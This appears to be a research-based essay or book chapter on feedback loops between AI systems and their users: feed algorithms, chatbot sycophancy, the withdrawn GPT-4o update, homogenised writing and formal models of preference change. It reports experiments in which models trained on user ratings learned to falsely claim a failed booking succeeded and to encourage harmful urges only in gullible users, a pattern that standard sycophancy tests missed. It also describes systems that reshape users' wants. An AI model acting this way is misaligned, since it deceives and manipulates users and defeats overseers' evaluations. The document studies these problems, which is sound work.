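Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether a working recommender changes people's opinions. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Without the company's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the study.

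About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. The researchers measured the effect of turning the algorithm on by comparing the people in this group who switched feeds with those who stayed. They used the remaining participants to measure the effect of turning it off. The table gives both effects in percentage points.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
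|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Turning the algorithm on had statistically significant effects, but turning it off did not. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, about enough to take someone from the middle of the population to the 55th percentile. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with, how they felt about the two parties, or their wellbeing.

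Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, demoted posts from traditional media, and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following these activists after the algorithm was switched off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. This is part of the feedback loop, because the recommendations changed whom people followed and therefore what they saw later.

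The randomisation makes this strong evidence that X's algorithm influenced opinions, at least among people who had previously avoided it. They may differ from the majority, who already used it. But the experiment does not show that the system changed people to make them easier to please, as happened in the simulations. A recommender that only promoted the content with the highest predicted engagement might have had the same effect.

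Piccardi and colleagues made more precise changes to the feed. They recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024, before the presidential election, and installed a browser extension that reordered their algorithmic feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence, and flagged any post with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds for a week and showed others extra flagged posts. Each group had a control group whose feeds stayed the same. One of the researchers told Northeastern University's news site that they did not remove any posts.

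Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals that only just exclude zero. The researchers compare the effects to about three years of change in American public opinion, which makes them sound larger than two points out of 100, but a week is a short time for such changes.

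The experiment also provides some of the best evidence about engagement as a proxy. In surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness about 4 points lower. Extra hostile posts raised both by similar amounts. Neither showing fewer hostile posts nor showing more had a significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked or reshared posts. A company that tracked only these measures could make its users angrier without noticing.

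A platform could presumably also make its users less angry without losing much business, although a larger study might find a small loss. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that feeds which favour engagement already amplify hostile posts, because political posts get more engagement than others. But they found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so any such amplification would be a side effect of promoting political posts in general.

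### What a few weeks can miss

Earlier experiments mostly found no political effects. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This substantially changed the mix of political posts users saw, and they used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues also cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a system shows people more and more of what they already agree with.

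The results from X suggest that turning an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects, which is one reason for caution about the Meta experiment's null result. But that result could also be correct, since platforms promote different content and Meta's algorithms may have had little political influence.

A short experiment can also miss a slow change. The margin of error in Piccardi and colleagues' main results was about 2 degrees either way. If a feed made people 0.1 degrees colder towards the other party each week, a seven-week experiment with the same precision would probably miss the total change of 0.7 degrees. After a year, the change would exceed 5 degrees. The University of St.Gallen, where one of Gauthier's co-authors works, similarly suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while party identity may take much longer than several weeks to change.

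We can't multiply a weekly effect by 52, however, because some effects fade. The differences in anger and sadness were no longer significant when Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people after the experiment. Users may also get used to a new feed, or learn to avoid what upsets them.

Experiments on individuals also miss any effect that the compared groups share. If politicians write angrier posts because a platform rewards them, people with the algorithmic feed and people with the chronological feed may both see those posts. To detect the shared effect, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole country or region and compare people's posts and beliefs there with those elsewhere.

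Testing for the kind of preference shift in the simulations would require a different experiment, in which a platform randomly assigned users to recommenders that differed only in how far ahead they were trained to optimise. Researchers would ask users what they wanted from the service at the start and again over a year or more, and whether they were glad of any change. If the long-horizon recommender moved users further towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, this would be direct evidence that it had learned to change its users. Only a platform could run such an experiment, and it would have to be willing to publish a potentially embarrassing result.

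## Chatbots trained on approval and the people who talk to them

Developers of recommender systems have to guess from clicks whether people got what they wanted, but chatbot developers can ask them. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, and developers also pay people to compare answers. These ratings are still a proxy, since people usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they know whether it was right, and they may like it because it agrees with them.

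### From a rating to a reward

A developer first trains a model to predict text, then trains it on examples of good answers. Approval becomes important in the next stage, reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, scores its answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

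People cannot read every answer a model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a number *r* that fits their choices:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If two answers have the same reward, raters are equally likely to prefer either. Raters prefer an answer with one extra point of reward 73% of the time.

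Training a chatbot on approval can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to assess her business plan, which has a serious flaw. One answer points out the flaw and another praises the plan. If 60% of raters prefer the praise, it scores about 0.4 points higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to maximise its score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the chatbot would praise such plans every time, even though 40% of raters preferred the criticism.

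The user wants to know whether her plan will work. Ratings are a good proxy for helpfulness when people can check the answer, as a programmer can by running code. They are a worse proxy when the results of advice take months to appear, and in those cases they can encourage sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

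On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

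The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in a post in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

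Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

User approval therefore misled OpenAI twice, first in the reward and then in the check on the result. A trial that measures approval is unlikely to reveal that a model has become too good at winning it. However, OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback over the weekend when it recognised the problem, so feedback from a much larger group may have helped expose what the earlier ratings missed.

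This is strong evidence that sycophancy can get past a large developer's tests, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the thumbs-up reward and kept the other changes. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations makes sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI also learned that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. People can rarely check such advice, so this shift could have made ratings a poorer proxy even if nobody's taste in answers had changed.

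### Learning whom to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model's only reward is user ratings. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the model on those with especially good or bad ratings, and used the new version in the next round.

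In one setting, the model was supposed to book a ticket, but the tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model reported it. The model learned to claim it had booked the ticket, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In another setting, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

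Some simulated users described a harmful urge, such as wanting to take drugs, and rated the model highly if it encouraged them to act on it. Because most real people would not do this, Williams and colleagues divided the users into a gullible minority who rewarded encouragement and a majority who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else good advice.

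A made-up example shows why training can favour this. Suppose good advice pleases 90% of ordinary users and 20% of gullible ones, while encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gullible ones.

| The model's strategy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 88.6% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for the gullible 2% | 90.0% |

The targeted strategy gains only 1.4 percentage points, but training that rewards approval will favour it if the model can tell the two groups apart. In the experiments, the background information about each user was enough for the model to do so, and the result held even when this information did not describe anyone as gullible.

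A model trained on paid raters' judgements has less opportunity to do this, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate it. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite another group's study with human raters, in which this kind of training made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

Average scores can hide behaviour that a model directs at only some users. The researchers ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on their trained models, and the scores often barely changed. When only 2% of users in training had been gullible, the scores were indistinguishable from the original model's.

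The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers chose how those users would respond, so the results cannot show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful urge. They do show that a chatbot can learn through training to single out such people even if they are uncommon. The researchers also tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps, which in theory increases the incentive to manipulate people. This did not significantly increase the harm, but the training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with better methods.

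### How sycophantic current models are

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

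The endorsement rate counts only replies that clearly approved or clearly disapproved of the user's action. For general advice, that was only 885 of the typical model's 3,027 answers. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the excluded replies in different ways. On the Reddit posts, they made the models give only a verdict, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use might side with the user and still mention the other person's feelings.

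The models are also no longer new. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), places the tests between March and August 2025. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested a more recent small model, GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions and with three sets of instructions about how to treat the user. The table omits the mildest of the sycophantic versions.

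| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy after the user pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

With no special instructions, the model was still fairly sycophantic. Changing the instructions was enough to raise its accuracy by 22 percentage points, so it was able to hold on to many more correct answers. But the simulated user pushed for an incorrect or alternative answer, so a model could do well just by being stubborn, whereas a good adviser should also change its mind when the user is right.

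We cannot tell from these studies whether models in general have become less sycophantic since 2025. The two groups used different tests, and one small model may not be typical of its developer's larger models.

### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues then tested how sycophantic answers affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table compares those who got the sycophantic version with those who got the critical one.

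| | First reading experiment | Second reading experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

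People also preferred the flattering version. Across the three experiments, they rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In the second reading experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI system, but the flattery affected both groups' judgements about equally.

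All these comparisons are between a flattering chatbot and a critical one. The critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from it making people doubt themselves rather than from the flattering one making them self-righteous. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

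For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) created a neutral chatbot by using a second model to remove approving language from its replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and tried just as hard to see the other person's point of view. The researchers did not measure willingness to apologise, so this does not contradict Cheng and colleagues' results. But it suggests that flattery may have a smaller effect, compared with a neutral answer, than Cheng and colleagues' figures imply.

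Certainty follows a similar pattern. Over three weeks, people who talked to Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who talked to a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who talked to the neutral one. When Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week, those who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who talked to the ordinary model, but no more likely to change them.

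A regression table in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) shows that chats with an ordinary model somewhat narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, compared with a control group. Chats with a more sycophantic version had no clear effect on the gap. If this holds more widely, part of the harm of a flattering chatbot may be that it doesn't moderate people's views as an ordinary one would.

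Participants' ratings in Naveed and Fain's study also help explain what people reward. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model. People may dislike disagreement more than they enjoy extra flattery, or the ordinary model may already flatter them enough. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

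A second group of 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The researchers used another language model to grade the finished emails and found no significant difference in quality between the versions. For this simple task, the accuracy-first chatbot was therefore less popular without being measurably more useful.

People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. But Cheng and colleagues' participants called the flattering chatbot objective about as often as the critical one. A thumbs-up button records only whether people liked the answer, not whether they noticed the flattery.

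### Do changed users rate answers differently?

Flattery creates a feedback loop only if it changes people in a way that affects the next model. For example, people who got used to flattering answers might start to rate honest ones lower. The next version, trained on these ratings, would then flatter people more.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing this. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks and answered questions after each one. People in the sycophantic group felt increasingly understood by their chatbot, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. The neutral group's scores also rose, but more slowly. Since the chatbots stayed the same, the change must have come from the people or from what they chose to talk about.

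All ratings except feeling understood stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. The sycophantic group found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them than the neutral group did, but these differences were there from the beginning.

The sycophantic chatbot slightly changed how people felt about others. Its users were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), and their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller. They did not spend less time with others, and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

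People also choose an AI system more readily after they have talked to one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI system, then randomly assigned them a partner. After five minutes, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI system said they would choose an AI system next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. In a separate study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only if the conversations were personal.

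People who had wanted an AI partner also rated their conversations with it more highly than people who had wanted a human did, although a language model scored the AI's replies in the transcripts as equally empathetic for both groups. Someone whose preference moves towards AI might therefore start rating it more highly. Shi and colleagues did not test this, however, and people who come to prefer AI through exposure may not behave like those who preferred it from the start.

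Higher ratings overall would not necessarily change the next model either, because the reward formula uses only the difference between two answers' ratings. If a user starts to rate every answer one point higher, that difference stays the same, and so does the training. Exposure could make the next model more sycophantic only if users raised their ratings of flattering answers more than their ratings of honest ones.

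A simple experiment could test this by having people use different chatbots for several weeks, then rate the same set of honest and flattering answers without knowing where they came from. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to choose between the three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. But these people had tried each chatbot for only a few minutes, so the result shows what people preferred without weeks of exposure.

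Ratings could also shift without anyone's taste changing, if people who like flattery are more likely to keep using the product. Suppose a chatbot has 200 users. Half of them like flattery and approve of 80% of its answers, while the other half approve of 40%, so overall approval is 60%. If 90 of the first group and 60 of the second return next month, approval rises to 64%. The developer might conclude that the chatbot had improved. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site lost its variety of readers in a similar way.

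We have reasonable evidence that training on approval can produce flattery, and good evidence that people prefer flattering answers to critical ones. There is some evidence that weeks of use change what people expect from chatbots and from each other. Nobody seems to have shown that these changes altered the ratings and thereby made a later model more sycophantic.

### Picking up a model's bias

People can take on a model's biases without rating anything. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using experiments with 1,401 participants. In one task, people briefly saw a group of faces and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. They leaned slightly towards "sad". The researchers trained an algorithm on these answers, and it labelled groups "sad" even more often. When new participants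 saw the algorithm's judgements alongside their own, they became more likely to answer "sad".

The algorithm can exaggerate a bias for the same reason that a chatbot can exaggerate its raters' preferences. Suppose people look at an ambiguous group of faces and 53% say "sad". An algorithm that has to predict the most common answer will output "sad" every time. This is the best possible prediction, but people who learn from it will see a much stronger pattern than they would in other people's answers.

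Glickman and Sharot found that biases grew significantly more when people interacted with AI systems than when they interacted with other people. They attribute this partly to the systems' tendency to amplify bias and partly to how people perceive AI. Participants often didn't realise how much the system had influenced them, so asking people whether a chatbot has changed their judgement is probably unreliable.

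Imitation can also help people. In another of the experiments, participants who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate, much as Go players seem to have improved by studying engines. The experiments followed bias from people to an algorithm and back to other people. No new algorithm was then trained on those people's changed judgments, so the results don't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

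### Borrowed words and similar ideas

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, words that it uses often, such as "delve", suddenly became more common in scientific papers. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues measured this by comparing how often words appeared in biomedical abstracts with what earlier trends predicted. They estimated from the excess that language models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts published in 2024.

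This is good evidence about how many scientists use chatbots, but it doesn't show much about how scientists write without them. If a researcher pastes her draft into a chatbot and accepts its version, the abstract will contain words the chatbot tends to use, even if she never uses them herself. Go records don't have this problem because professionals play tournament games without an engine. A new corner pattern is therefore something the player has learned.

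Speech is better evidence of a change in the person. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues transcribed about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of academic institutions and found that words associated with ChatGPT became more frequent after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that a chatbot had edited. Others may have picked up the words from papers or colleagues without using a chatbot much, in which case chatbots would have changed their speech indirectly. Saying "delve" more often is harmless. Researchers study such words because they are easy to count, but the counts don't show whether people's ideas have changed too.

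Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser ran an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories by writers with this option to be more creative and better written, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But these stories were also more similar to one another, so the help that each writer had a reason to accept left readers with less variety. In a 2025 study of 118 people from India and the United States, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha found that when the Indian participants wrote with an AI system's suggestions, their style moved towards that of the Americans.

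This loss of variety, or homogenisation, may persist after people stop using the model. Qinghan Liu and colleagues tested this with 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over several days. When those students had to work without it, their performance returned to its earlier level, but their ideas remained more alike than those of students who had never used it. The researchers found the same 30 days after the experiment. This is the right kind of test because it measures how people write without the tool, but 61 students from one experiment are too few to show how large or how common the lasting effect is.

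If people do become more alike, later models may learn from less varied text. The text can also become more uniform without any change in the people, because developers who collect it from the internet will also collect passages written by models. Both have much the same effect on the next model's training data, but the difference matters a lot for the people, since a writer who has only copied a model's paragraph can stop copying.

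### Beliefs that come back as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language models and their users could reinforce each other's beliefs until a whole population confidently believes something false. In the paper's mathematical model, this happens only if there is a feedback loop, in which the language model learns from people who have learned from it, and people trust the language model too much.

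A simple example shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose the available evidence makes people think a false claim is twice as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 67%. A chatbot learns from what they write and also gives odds of 2 to 1. If a user treats this as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds:

2 × 2 = 4, or a probability of 80%

The next chatbot learns from people who now put the odds that the claim is true at 4 to 1. If they again treat its answer as new evidence, their odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, and after another round to 256 to 1, or 99.6%, although nobody has learned anything new about the claim since the beginning. If the user had realised that the chatbot was only repeating what people like her already thought, she would have stayed at 67%.

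The example leaves out that people also learn from experience and from others who disagree, and that a developer can train a model on new research or correct its errors. It also assumes that the chatbot has no evidence of its own. A chatbot trained on far more text than its user has read often has evidence she lacks, and then she should change her mind.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* supports its mathematics with simulations. In these, the variety of beliefs falls well before the population settles on a false belief, so a fall in variety could serve as an early warning. The researchers looked for this fall in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They found that the range of concepts narrowed around the release of new versions of the model, which they say partially supports the hypothesis.

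A new version can also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks, either of which could narrow the range of concepts without changing what anyone believes. And people can come to agree because they have learned the truth. To find evidence of lock-in, researchers would have to follow the same people across several versions, ask them about claims known to be true or false, and check whether they became more confident in the false ones after a model had learned those claims from its users.

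## Telling improvement from distortion

Suppose a student practises with a program that grades essays, and over a year her marks rise from 60 to 75. She may have become a better writer, or she may have learned what the program rewards, and her marks would look the same in both cases. The same difficulty arises when Go professionals study with KataGo and then score higher when KataGo evaluates their moves.

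People usually use a skill to pursue a goal that is separate from the score, such as winning games or persuading readers. Researchers can therefore test for improvement by measuring performance against a standard the model did not supply, without the model's help, or in situations the model never covered. When a model changes what people want, it is much less clear what would count as evidence of improvement.

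### Games against people

Tournament results do not depend on an engine's evaluation of the moves, but they cannot reveal an improvement that all players share. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) avoided this problem because chess computers reached some countries before others. Companies began selling them in Western Europe in 1977, while most players in the Soviet Union could not get them until after 1989. The study covers more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Western European players improved once they could buy the computers, and players in the former Soviet Union began to catch up after 1989.

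The end of the Cold War changed much else for Soviet players, so the timing alone does not prove that computers caused the improvement. But early chess computers were better opponents for someone playing white, and people improved more with white than with black. Players who were already stronger than the computers of their day did not benefit. A general change in chess life would not easily produce either pattern.

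In the same games, players with access to chess computers were less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunder, even though they had become better at chess overall. Gaessler and Piezunka's explanation is that a computer does not get tired and make the mistakes a person makes, so people who trained with one had less practice at punishing such mistakes. Poker players who practise only against a solver's strategy might develop a similar weakness, which could lose them a lot of money.

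*AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) proposes using an engine's score to break ties in chess tournaments, and argues that raising this score rarely conflicts with winning. Any engine-like idea that raised a player's score would also help her win, so she would want to learn it anyway. This is plausible for most moves, but Praggnanandhaa's neglected opening at the Candidates Tournament is a counterexample, because he improved his chances against a person with a move that engines had scored lower.

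*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) checked whether Go moves that an engine rated as better went with more wins. Before a strong engine became public, the average professional move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or roughly 30%, and further analysis indicated that the better moves led to wins. This makes it more likely that the professionals really improved. Some habits they took from the engine could still be bad, because its scores would predict wins even if it were right about most moves and wrong about a few.

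### Taking the model away

People's results when working with a model may be a poor measure of their own ability. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2022) compared ordinary chess with chess played with an engine's help. Success in the assisted games was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how well people played on their own.

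Professional Go passes this test almost automatically, as Choi and colleagues point out, because players may not use a program during a match. The students in Liu and colleagues' ChatGPT experiment failed it because their improvement in performance did not last, while the loss of variety persisted.

Whether failing this test matters depends on what people want. Someone who gets lost without her navigation system has not become a better navigator, but she still arrives sooner with it and may be content to rely on it. A student whose teacher wants her to learn to write can't rely on a chatbot in the same way, and neither can a doctor rely on a diagnostic program if she has to notice when it is wrong.

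### Unfamiliar situations

A player could do well without an engine's help by remembering its answers, so Shin and colleagues looked at Go positions that nobody could have memorised. They found that professionals had improved there too. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, however, the gap between professionals and the engine narrowed visibly only in the first 50 moves of the game, and not in moves 51 to 140. Professionals may have learned principles that apply only to openings, or they may also have improved slightly later in the game, but by too little to detect among the larger mistakes that people make there.

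*Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) tested another kind of transfer, whether players on the chess website Lichess who had an engine analyse their games against bots then played more accurately against people. The researchers sampled 3,000 players and examined up to 50 of each one's games against people. The total number of games a player had analysed made no clear difference. Analysing losses helped, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions reported.

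The paper equates the benefit of analysing a single loss with that of a one-standard-deviation rise in rating. Nobody becomes that much stronger by studying one game, so accuracy is probably only a loose measure of strength. Players who choose to study their losses may also differ from those who don't.

Nobody seems to have tried a test of this kind on poker players. A researcher could show them bets in sizes that popular solution libraries leave out, such as 170% of the pot, record their decisions, and then run a solver on those situations. Players who understood why a solver calls or folds should do better than players who had only memorised its frequencies. But this test would still judge players' decisions against a solver's, so the researcher would also need to know how much money those decisions made against real opponents.

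### When the judge changes too

If someone comes to prefer angry political videos, no lost game will show her that the new preference is a mistake. Asking whether she is satisfied does not settle the question either, because, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, a system can score well on expressed preferences by respecting what people want or by shaping what they come to want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises the problem. Researchers commonly describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action *a* in the current state of the world *s*, the world moves to a new state *s*′, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) scores the result. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

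Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can now change θ as well as *s*, and each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′). The same action can therefore score differently under the reward function she has today and the one she will have next month. They call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function she could come to have.

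In the paper's main example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At first, he values a day without them at 10 and a day with them at −100. Afterwards, he values a day without them at −100 and a day with them at 100. The table compares two policies over three days.

| Wants used to judge | Never show them | Show them every day |
|---|---|---|
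| His original wants | 30 | −300 |
| A conspiracy theorist's wants | −300 | 300 |
| His actual wants on each day | 30 | 100 |

The policies rank in opposite orders under his original wants and his later ones. In the last row, showing him the theories scores -100 on the first day and 100 on each of the next two. A system trained to maximise how much it pleases him each day, summed over three days, would therefore convert him. Over two days it would leave him alone, because that totals 20 and showing him the theories totals 0.

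Other numbers can lead to the same result. If the converted man valued each day of conspiracy theories at 40, a system planning over four days or fewer would leave him alone, but over five days it would earn 60 by converting him and 50 by leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for people with two possible sets of wants, where a change from one to the other is permanent. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than it could ever be without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

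### Four standards for changed wants

Judging by the man's original wants would protect him, but it would also count against changes that people are glad of, such as a new taste in music. This standard works worst for a person whose wants were bad for him to begin with. If the man had already been a conspiracy theorist when he started using the system, a system optimised for his original wants would have kept showing him the theories, and would have drawn him back if he had started to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

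Judging an AI assistant by what its user originally wanted does not even reliably prevent it from influencing the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. By that standard, the assistant should push him to become a poet and to remain one while he is miserable.

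One advantage of judging by a person's later wants is that people often learn from experience. *static vs dynamic alignment*, a forum post, argues that an AI system should follow what a person wants now instead of what she wanted when developers trained it. This seems right if she changed her mind by herself, but a system that can change her mind can also make her approve of what it did. Judged by the man's wants at the end, converting him is the better policy even if the system has only one day, because he scores that day at 100 once converted and would have scored a day without the theories at 10 if he had not been. Similarly, a user may be sincerely pleased with a chatbot that has flattered him into certainty.

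Many philosophers would appeal instead to what the person would endorse after informed reflection. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI system should aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A related 1952 theory by the philosopher Roderick Firth required an ideal judge to be omniscient. Nobody can put a real person in such a state, so someone has to guess what she would conclude, and whoever guesses will be tempted to assume that she would agree with them.

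A more modest version gives priority to judgements that people have thought through. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that when people's answers to moral questions change over time, an AI system should follow changes that come from deliberation and disregard random ones. This approach requires researchers to know why each answer changed. It also doesn't help much if the system has influenced the ideas people deliberate with. The convert may think hard about the theories and come to believe them more firmly.

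The remaining standard is based on how the change came about. It permits changing someone by giving her reasons and true information, but not by deceiving or threatening her. This is hard to apply to a recommender, which mostly works by selecting what to show. A feed containing only true reports of violent crime could make someone afraid to leave her house. Similarly, a law school ranking can capture an applicant's values even if she has read exactly how the magazine calculates it. Judging a change by its means therefore requires a theory of which means are legitimate, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

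### Eight rules and two examples

Carroll and colleagues compared eight precise rules for what an AI system should maximise. The table gives each rule's result in the conspiracy example, when the man starts out not believing the theories, and in the poet example.

| Rule | Wants that count | Converts the man? | Pushes the poet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His wants at each moment | Yes | No |
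| Final reward | His wants at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | His wants at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The wants he would have had without the system | No | Yes |
| Myopic reward | His wants now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One set of wants that somebody has chosen | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Constrained real-time reward | His wants at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | No | No |
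| ParetoUD | All the wants he could come to have | No | No |

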